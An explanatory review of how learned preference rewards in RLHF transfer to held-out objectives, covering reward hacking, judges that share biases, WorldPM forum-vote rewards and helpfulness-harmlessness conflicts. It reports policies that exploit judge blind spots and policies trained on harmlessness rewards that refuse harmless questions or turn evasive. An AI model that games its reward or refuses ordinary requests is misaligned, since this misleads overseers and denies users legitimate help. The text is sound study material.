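# Do learned preference rewards transfer to objectives they were never trained on, or does the policy exploit the judge?

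## What a learned preference reward is and what it means for it to transfer

A learned preference reward, usually called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a candidate output and returns one number, which should be higher for outputs that people, or an AI system standing in for them, would prefer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. They then use its scores to improve a separate model, the policy, which writes the answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT is its landmark example. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that comparisons are practical because qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct answer to imitate, and people often find it much easier to compare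 two answers than to write an ideal one.

The reward only approximates the target objective, which is what the designers actually want. Votes on a question-and-answer forum, for instance, record which answers readers liked, and readers sometimes like wrong answers. Designers therefore also check the policy on a held-out metric, a measure of quality that they didn't use to train the reward or the policy. It might be a set of exam questions with known answers, a different reward model, or a panel of people. If the held-out metric rises along with the reward, the reward may have captured something general about good answers, or the policy may have found a kind of output that both the reward model and the held-out metric overrate.

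### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models start life as language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the usual construction: developers replace the model's last layer with one that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and output y. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links that number to a rater's choice. It makes the probability that a rater prefers output a to output b depend only on the difference between their scores:

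P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average loss over the data, where the loss for one comparison is −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 2.0 and answer b at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 implies a probability of 0.82 that a rater picks a. If the rater did pick a, the loss is 0.20. If the rater picked b, the loss is 1.70, and training corrects the scores about four and a half times as strongly. If ten raters compare the same pair and seven pick a, the loss is smallest when the difference is 0.85, which implies a probability of 0.7.

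Adding 100 to both scores changes none of this. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons identify only differences in reward, so a score has no natural zero. And because raters compare answers to the same prompt, a score of 3 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another.

The loss includes which answer raters chose but not why they chose it. If longer answers win more often, whatever the reason, they will get higher scores. The formula also treats all raters as sharing one set of preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring those differences can bias the estimated reward.

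### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy draws n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The standard measure of how much this shifts the distribution of outputs is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable each output has become, taken over the outputs that best-of-n produces. It is zero when nothing has changed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) tabulates an upper bound on this divergence of log(n) − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 for the best of 4 and 3.6 for the best of 100.

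Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and can move it much further. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of outputs (64 in that paper), and the reward model scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each output's "advantage". Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. GRPO then makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and caps how much any one update can gain by moving the policy. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an additional model to provide a baseline, while GRPO uses the group mean.

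GRPO uses only relative scores, so it doesn't matter that the Bradley-Terry model leaves the zero point of the reward undefined. When every output in a group scores the same, the advantages vanish and the group contributes almost nothing to learning, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes. But when the outputs are about equally good and their scores differ slightly because of errors in the reward model, dividing by the standard deviation makes those errors count as much as real differences in quality, and the policy learns from them.

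Developers usually add a KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point. The policy then maximises the average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a frozen reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution, which multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one output scores 2 points above another, the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by 7.4 when β = 1 and by 55 when β = 0.5.

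The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. An output that is better and one that only scores as if it were better get the same boost. In practice the penalty is often weak. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used 0.001, which probably had little effect for most of training.

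### Scorer transfer and policy transfer

A reward shows scorer transfer when it correctly ranks fixed outputs by a metric it wasn't trained on. It shows policy transfer when a policy optimised on the reward improves on such a metric. Scorer transfer is much easier to test because it requires only output pairs with known winners and no training run. Most reward model benchmarks test only scorer transfer.

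However, accuracy is always relative to a particular set of pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of pairs, drawn from a stated distribution, that the reward model and the true reward order the same way. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, and those scores change the policy's outputs.

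Suppose that one output in a hundred contains a flourish that the reward model badly overrates. This is a blind spot, a kind of output that a judge (anything that scores outputs) systematically scores too high. Only 2% of random pairs include such an output, so even if the reward model gets every one of those pairs wrong, its accuracy falls by at most two points, a drop few benchmarks would reveal. But best-of-100 sampling produces at least one such output on 63% of prompts, and if the overrating is large enough, that output is selected. A GRPO group of 64 contains at least one on 47% of prompts. If one output far outscores 63 others with nearly equal scores, it gets an advantage of almost 8, so the flourish becomes common after some training.

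In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model became less accurate as the outputs it compared became more optimized. It picked the human-preferred answer 74% of the time among outputs from the base models, 70% among outputs already selected using a reward, and 67% among outputs from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The reward model had trained on data from all three sources, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the whole drop, and better answers are also harder to tell apart.

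A reward model's accuracy on fixed outputs only partly predicts how well a policy optimised against it will do. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true ("gold") reward, with the other nine as imperfect proxies. They optimised a policy against every model and compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement in gold reward its policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. The gold reward was itself a reward model built from the same base model as the proxies, so accuracy could be an even weaker predictor of how humans would judge the policy.

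Work on public reward models points the same way. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the results of RLHF. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor, mostly from unseen human prompts. Its scores track best-of-n results closely, but for PPO they give only a helpful signal. A high-scoring reward model could still produce a poor policy when the two came from different model lineages. Policy transfer therefore depends on the reward and the policy together, and no ranking of reward models alone can settle it. (An accurate reward can also fail by teaching very slowly, as Razin and colleagues proved.)

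### Exploitation

Exploitation is a rise in score that comes from the judge's errors rather than from better outputs. It does not require anything like intent, because a policy that samples widely and keeps what scores well will keep outputs the judge overrates as well as good ones.

Transfer is a matter of degree. As the judge's score rises, quality may rise by less, or it may fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes a related distinction about the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In the "weak" version, further optimisation does not help the true goal, and in the "strong" version it does harm. Which version occurs depends on how often the judge makes very large errors.

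*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear case of quality rising less than the score. On questions about charts, a reward for correct formatting alone rose 4.7-fold while answer accuracy rose 1.1-fold. That reward was a fixed rule rather than a learned preference, so it shows the pattern in an extreme form. The best-of-n runs of Wen and colleagues give more direct evidence of quality falling. As selection grew stronger, the gold score declined noticeably for nearly every proxy when one model served as the gold reward, but barely dropped when another did. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies exploiting a deliberately biased judge scored lower on in-domain benchmarks than a policy trained on an unbiased judge, though they may still have improved on the starting model.

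### Two judges that share a bias

The usual safeguard is to score the trained policy with a second judge. How much that score proves depends on what the two judges have in common, and a simple model gives the exact relationship.

Let q be an output's true quality, s a bias both judges share, such as extra credit for confident prose, and e1 and e2 errors specific to each judge. The training judge, which selects the outputs, scores each one q + s + e1, and the held-out judge scores it q + s + e2. All four terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. On random outputs, both judges seem fairly accurate. Each ranks about 70% of pairs correctly by quality, and they agree with each other on 73%.

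Suppose we draw 100 outputs and keep the one that the training judge scores highest. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The training judge's score has variance 3, or a standard deviation of 1.73, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × 1.73 = 4.34. Quality, the shared bias and e1 have equal variance, so each contributes a third of that score, or 1.45 on average. The held-out judge's score does not contain e1, and its own error, e2, averages zero because it played no part in the selection. The held-out judge's score therefore rises by 1.45 + 1.45 = 2.90 on average.

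The held-out judge appears to confirm two-thirds of the gain, and half of what it confirms is shared bias. Stronger selection raises every number and leaves the proportions alone:

| Outputs drawn | Gain, training judge | Gain, held-out judge | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 2.90 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | 3.74 | 1.87 |

The one-third share for quality follows a formula that Wen and colleagues use, the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus error.

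In this model, a held-out judge's usefulness depends more on its independence than on its accuracy. If it lost its share of s and its private error became ten times as variable, it would be a poor guide to any single output, but its average gain over many prompts would be 1.45, exactly the gain in quality. If instead each judge's total error stayed the same but 95% of its variance were common to both judges, the held-out judge's gain would be 4.20, about two-thirds of it bias.

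Real judges seem to be uncomfortably close to that end. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, one to train a model and the other to monitor it, and notes that metrics commonly generate the training data for reward models. Gehrmann prompted language models to judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, and they matched the human label 70 to 74% of the time. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of cases, whereas independent errors at that accuracy would give about 60% agreement. Some of the excess may come from mistakes in the human labels, since human raters agreed with one another on only 73%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 among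 juries of MiniMax models. It also found that mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

Splitting the training data helps with only part of this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained one set of reward models on half of its comparisons and another set on the other half, then optimised policies against the first set. The two sets gave similar scores early in training, but later the held-out models scored the policy lower. That gap corresponds to e1. Errors that both sets share, because they come from the raters or the base models, would not produce a gap, and the paper cautions that the two sets may have "correlated robustness failures".

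The model is too optimistic in one respect, because quality never falls in it. When quality and error are jointly normal, selection lowers quality only if the judge's scores correlate negatively with quality from the start. This follows from the share of the score gain that reflects better quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives this share for correlated errors as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a rare blind spot that the judges share, selection can lower quality even if scores and quality correlate positively at first. Suppose one output in a hundred has a flourish that lowers quality by 2 yet adds a net 8 points to both judges' scores. Picking the best of 10 still raises quality by about 0.6,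 because the flourish is rare. Picking the best of 100 lowers quality by about 0.6, while the held-out judge's score rises by more than 6.

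## A reward learned from forum votes, tested on correctness and human preference

Question-and-answer forums provide millions of free comparisons, because any two answers to the same question with different vote totals can serve as a training pair. Developers want a reward trained on these pairs to identify correct answers and predict what users of AI assistants prefer, but votes don't directly measure either.

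Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used forum votes for preference model pretraining, a stage between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning on a small preference dataset. They built 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer boards, and 1.1 million from Reddit. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, where they treated the restored text as better. They then fine-tuned the models on other tasks, such as comparing summaries and making ethical judgements. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly raised accuracy for models above about a billion parameters and did nothing for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit shrank.

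This result shows that training on votes makes a new preference easier to learn. It doesn't quite show scorer transfer, because every model trained on the target task before its test. Two side experiments suggest what carried over. When Askell and colleagues replaced each ranked pair of posts with two separate good-or-bad judgements, accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 pairs from the new task was 5 points higher on average. They suspected that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the new task ranks things differently. Training on votes with the preference loss alone transferred poorly, and with enough fine-tuning data it was worse than skipping that stage. Adding a second loss, for imitating the better text, fixed this. They guessed that the preference loss alone teaches trivial features such as length.

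### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University built WorldPM to test what a reward model learns from forum votes without further fine-tuning. For each question, they drew two answers whose net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) differed, counting the questioner's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote. Most posts have only one reply and so yield no pair, but Stack Exchange still provided about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair only once.

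A larger vote margin did not consistently produce a more accurate reward. The reward learned from pairs that differed by one or two votes scored 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with 85.2% for pairs that differed by eleven or more. On RM-Bench, the pairs with the smaller margin did better, scoring 75.2% compared with 71.1%.

To choose a forum, Wang and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sources, and then on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. They tested each reward on pairs from elsewhere, where guessing would score 50%. "Arena users" are visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models. "Correctness" is the average score on five sets that pair a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels in RMB, and the last two benchmarks mix chat, reasoning and safety. ArmoRM, a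 published reward model, is included for reference.

| Training data | Arena users | RMB | Correctness | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 66.1 | 57.7 | 60.9 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 77.0 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 72.3 | 64.3 | 75.4 | 89.8 |

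A scorer trained on votes on mathematics answers transferred surprisingly well to Arena. It predicted users' choices as well as a scorer trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange, and somewhat better than ArmoRM. A scorer trained on votes from Stack Overflow, the programming board, did about as well. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences don't depend on the domain.

A less striking explanation is that the base language model may already encode much of what distinguishes a good answer, so almost any sensible comparison will teach the reward to score better answers higher. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained rewards without votes or ratings. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two and taught the reward to prefer the true continuation to continuations from other passages. Training on 11 million tokens raised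 a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 16.1 points on mathematics, 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the remaining topics. Their 7-billion-parameter reward reached 73.8% on the original RewardBench, against 83.3% for the reward trained on mathematics votes, though the comparison is rough because the base models differ and the scoring differs somewhat. Votes probably add something, but a good part of the transfer seems to occur without them.

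Wang and colleagues' filtering experiments are consistent with this. They used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to discard pairs where it gave the higher score to the answer with fewer votes. Filtering raised the Quora reward's score on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the Stack Exchange reward's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. They also trained rewards on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs, with the votes unchanged. These rewards scored 16 to 20% on RewardBench, so reversing their preferences would give 80 to 84%.

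Wang and colleagues take the consistency of this result as a reason not to treat the discarded votes as noise, which seems to give those votes too much credit. By construction, the label on every discarded pair was the opposite of the existing reward model's ranking, so the new reward learned the reverse of that model's preferences. The experiment shows how readily a language model picks up another judge's preferences, but provides little evidence about the votes.

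### What improves with more votes

For the full runs, Wang and colleagues tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve outside test sets, which they sorted into three groups. Adversarial tests pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a planted error or misses the question. Objective tests pair correct and incorrect answers in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Subjective tests record which answer was preferred by an Arena user, a trained annotator (in the HelpSteer2 dataset) or GPT-4.

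On adversarial tests, loss fell at every model size as the data grew. It followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage. On the six objective tests, results depended on model size. The 1.5-billion model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on a coding test and on instruction following, but became worse on harder sets such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six. On subjective tests, more votes didn't help any of the models, and the 72-billion model did about as well as the 7-billion one.

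The adversarial and objective results are scorer transfer, and on the objective tests the judge was a known answer or a program that checked the output. That makes a shared bias between the reward and its test much less likely, though not impossible. (Wang and colleagues themselves removed one model's answers from a coding test because the shorter answer was usually the correct one.)

The safety tests, reported in an appendix, don't follow any of these patterns. On RMB's harmlessness test, more data lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, left the 7-billion model's loss flat and raised the 72-billion model's. The rewards stayed as good at handling truly harmful requests, but late in training they did worse on harmless requests that only look dangerous. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward had become more cautious, for instance about weapons in video games, because knowledge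 about them might apply to real weapons.

They also report a "moment of epiphany" at about 12.6 million pairs, when the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss suddenly dropped. They interpret the drop as the model discovering a more general representation of preference. That may be right, but a drop in training loss isn't enough to show it.

### Why the subjective results stay flat

Wang and colleagues attribute this to style. They argue that Arena users and GPT-4 tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, and that WorldPM relies less on such features as it grows. If they are right, a larger WorldPM would judge substance better but score lower against these labellers because it no longer shares their taste.

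On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the reward's choices and the voters' choices correlated with length and formatting. Early in training, the reward's choices correlated with both features more strongly than the voters' did, and this excess tended to shrink with more data and larger models. Very early in training, the reward was right 82% of the time when the longer answer had won the vote and 57% of the time when the shorter one had. The first figure then held steady, while the second rose slowly.

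Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, give some reason to doubt how far such biases fade. They trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the same data, with each pair included in training for 20 models and left out for the other five. They then compared the two groups to find which pairs the models could judge only after training on them. The models partly memorised exceptions to simple patterns, such as cases where an answer from a usually favoured AI model lost. On pairs left out of training, they relied too heavily on length and on whether the answer complied with the request. But the datasets held only 58,000 and 137,000 pairs, and the main models had a billion parameters. WorldPM was trained on over a hundred times as many pairs, using each once, and its accuracy rose on pairs outside its training data. Memorisation can't explain that rise,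 although the reward may still have learned something peculiar to Stack Exchange.

To find out whether style explains the flat subjective results, Wang and colleagues fitted a small regression on each test set. It predicts the label from the difference in reward, D, and the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text, Z:

P(label prefers a) = sigmoid(αD + βZ).

The regression lets every reward model make the best use of the style features, so the remaining differences between models mostly reflect substance. On Arena and GPT-4 labels, this correction changed the results substantially, with larger changes for bigger models and longer training, as the style account predicts. It also revealed an advantage for the 72-billion-parameter model over the 7-billion one, except on the GPT-4 labels, where the larger model remained slightly behind.

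However, the corrected loss still didn't fall with more votes, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as an open question. The HelpSteer2 results make it harder to attribute this to style preferences in the labels, because they didn't improve with more votes either, and correcting for style barely changed them.

The line stays flat even though the regression refits α, the scale of the reward, for each model, which largely removes the effect of overconfidence. Without this refitting, overconfidence could produce the same flat line, because it can raise the loss on disputed pairs without changing how the reward ranks the answers. For example, if 70% of raters prefer answer a and the reward difference in its favor grows from 0.85 to 2, accuracy stays at 70% but the average loss rises from 0.61 to 0.73.

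Some Arena labels are wrong. In one pair, the question was whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The user preferred an answer that claimed to prove this false statement, while WorldPM gave the higher score to the answer with a counterexample. Wang and colleagues show three questionable Arena labels of this kind, but three chosen examples aren't enough to estimate how common they are.

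The model card for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* offers a broader explanation, that a subjective label averages many dimensions, some of which improve with scale while others get worse. HelpSteer2's annotators rated several dimensions separately, and the results partly support this explanation. WorldPM's loss increased on verbosity and complexity, both closely tied to length. But that doesn't explain why helpfulness, which depends much less on length, didn't improve.

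The flat line is probably due partly to bias in the labels and partly to a failure of the reward. Style bias hid a real advantage of the larger model on Arena labels, but it doesn't explain why more votes brought no gain. The simplest remaining explanation is that a few hundred thousand votes are enough for a reward model to learn most of what it can about these preferences from votes.

Later work on other reward models also finds that size helps little on preference tests. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found only marginal gains from scaling ordinary reward models up to 70 billion parameters, whereas models that write out a judgement improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs, and a prompted 235-billion-parameter language model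 in 69.8%. Neither result contradicts WorldPM's claim about objective tests. Later work casts more doubt on the claim that more data helps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained rewards on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, separately and combined. None matched a reward trained on a carefully curated mixture, and the paper concludes that adding more preference pairs is not enough.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

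Qwen recommends fine-tuning WorldPM before use. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both WorldPM and the plain Qwen2.5 models on the same preference datasets, which isolates the effect of the forum votes. With 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, starting from WorldPM raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the correct answer from 69.9% to 77.2% in mathematics and from 70.5% to 78.8% in programming. With 800,000 pairs from another dataset, it raised accuracy only from 79.4% to 83.0% in mathematics and from 82.3% to 82.4% in programming. Agreement with Arena users rose by 1.9 points with the small dataset and 0.8 with the large one.

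These results again measure the scorer. The mathematics and programming figures are the best evidence that training on votes gives a reward model information about correctness that its base model lacked, though other preference data can evidently provide much of the same information. Fine-tuning also made WorldPM worse at detecting planted factual errors in chat answers. It detected about 90% of them before fine-tuning, but afterward the 72-billion-parameter model detected 79 to 85%, depending on the dataset.

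The simplest test of policies was best-of-256, in which WorldPM picked the best of 256 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to each prompt. The prompts came from two benchmarks, Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, and each benchmark's AI judge graded the picks. WorldPM picked shorter answers as its training went on. On Arena Hard, its picks kept improving until about 10 million training pairs, and the 72-billion-parameter model's picks were clearly better than the 7-billion-parameter model's. On Alpaca Eval, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 0.6 million pairs, and without a correction for length, the scores largely tracked how long the answers were. The two judges are given different instructions, which probably matters. Arena Hard's judge is told that answers should be concise, while Alpaca Eval's is asked only which output is best from a human perspective.

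Wang and colleagues then trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Qwen's own preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM. They used each to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B by reinforcement learning with GRPO. QwQ-32B scored higher on all five internal benchmarks when trained with the WorldPM version: 64.5 against 56.6 on code, 66.2 against 61.2 on instruction following, 78.1 against 73.5 on creative writing, 62.4 against 60.1 on mathematics and 71.4 against 70.3 on open questions. On public benchmarks, the Arena Hard score rose from 91.1 to 93.1, while the Alpaca Eval and MT-Bench scores barely moved.

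This result shows policy transfer only as measured by AI judges. The internal benchmarks follow Arena Hard's method, so even the mathematics and code scores reflect an AI judge's assessments, not a count of correct answers. If these judges also favour concise answers, as WorldPM tends to, some of the gain could come from that shared preference. Wang and colleagues give no scores for QwQ-32B before this training, so the comparison shows which reward worked better but not how much either one helped.

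Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, provide a more demanding test, though their team overlaps with WorldPM's. They took the 72-billion WorldPM reward after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 100,000 pairs, and used it to train four policies with PPO. They then compared each policy with its starting point on 20 benchmarks. The changes, in points, were:

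| Policy | General tasks | Instruction following | Reasoning | Coding | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | +10.8 | +5.3 | +1.2 | +2.7 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.8 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.2 | +4.5 | +5.7 | −1.8 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +9.5 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −2.0 |

The policies improved a lot on general tasks and hardly at all on mathematics, and both Qwen policies got worse on knowledge. When used as a scorer, the same reward picks the correct mathematics answer in 78% of pairs, but most of that ability didn't carry over to the policies. This may not be exploitation, since three of the four policies already scored above 80 on mathematics and had little room to improve, but that doesn't explain the losses on knowledge. WorldPM raised every policy's average more than any of four conventional rewards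 of 7 to 27 billion parameters did, although for Llama the margin was only 0.2 points. WorldPM is also much larger than those rewards, so its advantage could come from the forum votes, its size, or both.

Fan and colleagues trained rewards on web text, without any votes, and used them for best-of-n and GRPO. Accuracy rose substantially on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems with known answers. The gains depended on a training penalty that keeps scores from becoming extreme. Without it, the reward's gain on RewardBench 2 was only slightly smaller, at 6.4 points instead of 7.7, but its best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K peaked early as n grew and then fell below that of picking answers at random.

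## Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, each tested on the other

Votes on mathematics answers could predict what Arena users prefer because both groups want much the same things from an answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness, however, sometimes conflict. If a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful, so a reward that has learned one objective will rank the answers in the wrong order for the other.

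*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how strong this effect is. Crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with language models. In some, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful of two replies. In others, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which the reward models learned to score lower. Bai and colleagues trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of helpfulness data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points.

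Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data scored far below 50% on the other test. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time. These models had learned something relevant, but it usually led them to score the worse response higher, which is different from a failure to transfer.

Training on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved the problem, especially for large models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a mixed reward model first identifies the kind of request and then applies the matching standard, and that larger models do this better. A separate experiment using the internal activations of their largest model makes this plausible.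 Without any harmful examples, a random harmful prompt looked more unusual than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time, and this rose to 94% with ten harmful examples. The activations therefore contain information that separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones, although this doesn't prove that the reward models use it.

Helpfulness and harmlessness were harder to balance in policies than in reward models. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. Because workers picked the more harmful reply, the comparisons showed the reward model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. A flat refusal was therefore enough for a very high score. Training on a larger share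 of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

The same training made small policies worse on unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Policies with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test but one when the prompt contained no worked examples, and stayed about level when it did. Large models already fine-tuned on Python solved more programming problems after training on conversations with almost no code. All these tests are scored against known answers or by running the code, so the gains can't come from fooling a judge. But a good prompt improved the original code model slightly more than the training did, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities easier to elicit.

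### One broad principle in place of a list

Mixing objectives works only if developers know which ones to include. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether one broad objective could cover problems nobody had listed. They replaced human raters with a language model that chose between two responses according to a written principle. The principles for one reward model targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The principles for another were nine variations on the question of which response is best for humanity.

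The good-for-humanity reward and the trait reward were both tested on nine sets of questions that pair a risky answer with a harmless one. At 175 billion parameters, the good-for-humanity reward did nearly as well as the trait reward on some of the sets. It did worst on claims to a self-identity, where it chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. At 52 billion parameters and below, the broad principles didn't work well.

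This is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem. The broad principles name none of the five traits, but one of them is to choose the response that puts humanity's good ahead of the AI's own interests, which comes close to describing self-preservation. The 97,706 training questions were also written to probe the five traits and others like them. So the reward model had seen these traits in training, and the language model that applied the principle to each pair did most of the generalising. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "good for humanity" then depends on what that language model learned from its training text.

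A test on ordinary harms, such as toxic language, is more convincing because the training questions didn't target them. On 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers agreed which was less harmful, the 175-billion-parameter good-for-humanity reward beat a reward of the same size trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. A version that used the same broad principles but only questions about the original five traits did worse, so the variety of questions seems to have mattered too.

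A policy trained on the good-for-humanity reward alone became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers comparing responses marked it down on harmlessness, because they were instructed to penalise evasion when both responses were harmless, but a model that predicts how harmful a conversation is, on a scale from 0 to 4, scored it as the least harmful of the three policies in the study. Adding human comparisons of helpfulness to the reward's training data prevented the evasiveness. The resulting policy was about as helpful as one trained explicitly on both objectives, and nearly as harmless.

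### Refusals of harmless questions

Bai and colleagues' comparisons, released as the dataset HH-RLHF, are still widely used. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trained 54 reward models on them, partly because the dataset keeps helpfulness and harmlessness separate. In October 2026, Lee, Cho and Park showed in *Which Preferences to Train On?* what can happen when a policy trains on a reward learned from only the harmlessness half.

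Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains a single policy to follow a weighting stated in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The policy's reward is the weighted sum of scores from two reward models, one trained on each half of HH-RLHF. They then scored the trained policy's outputs with reward models not used in training.

When the weighting strongly favoured harmlessness, the policies refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward scored these refusals positively, while the held-out reward scored them negatively. Every training method in the comparison had this problem, which suggests that the reward caused it rather than MAESTRO. Lee and colleagues give an example but no refusal rate, so it isn't clear how common such refusals were.

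Bai and colleagues had identified the likely cause. In the harmlessness data, someone is usually trying to provoke a harmful reply, so refusing is usually the better response. Few if any pairs show a needless refusal losing to a good answer. A reward trained only on these pairs has little basis for learning that refusal is better only when the request is harmful.

The effect didn't appear on BeaverTails, a second dataset, whose prompts are mostly harmful. Refusing a harmful prompt is correct, so the held-out reward also scores refusals highly. Less conflict between the two training rewards doesn't explain the result. On outputs from a policy not yet optimised for either reward, they ranked pairs the same way 26.0% of the time on HH-RLHF and 26.1% on BeaverTails.

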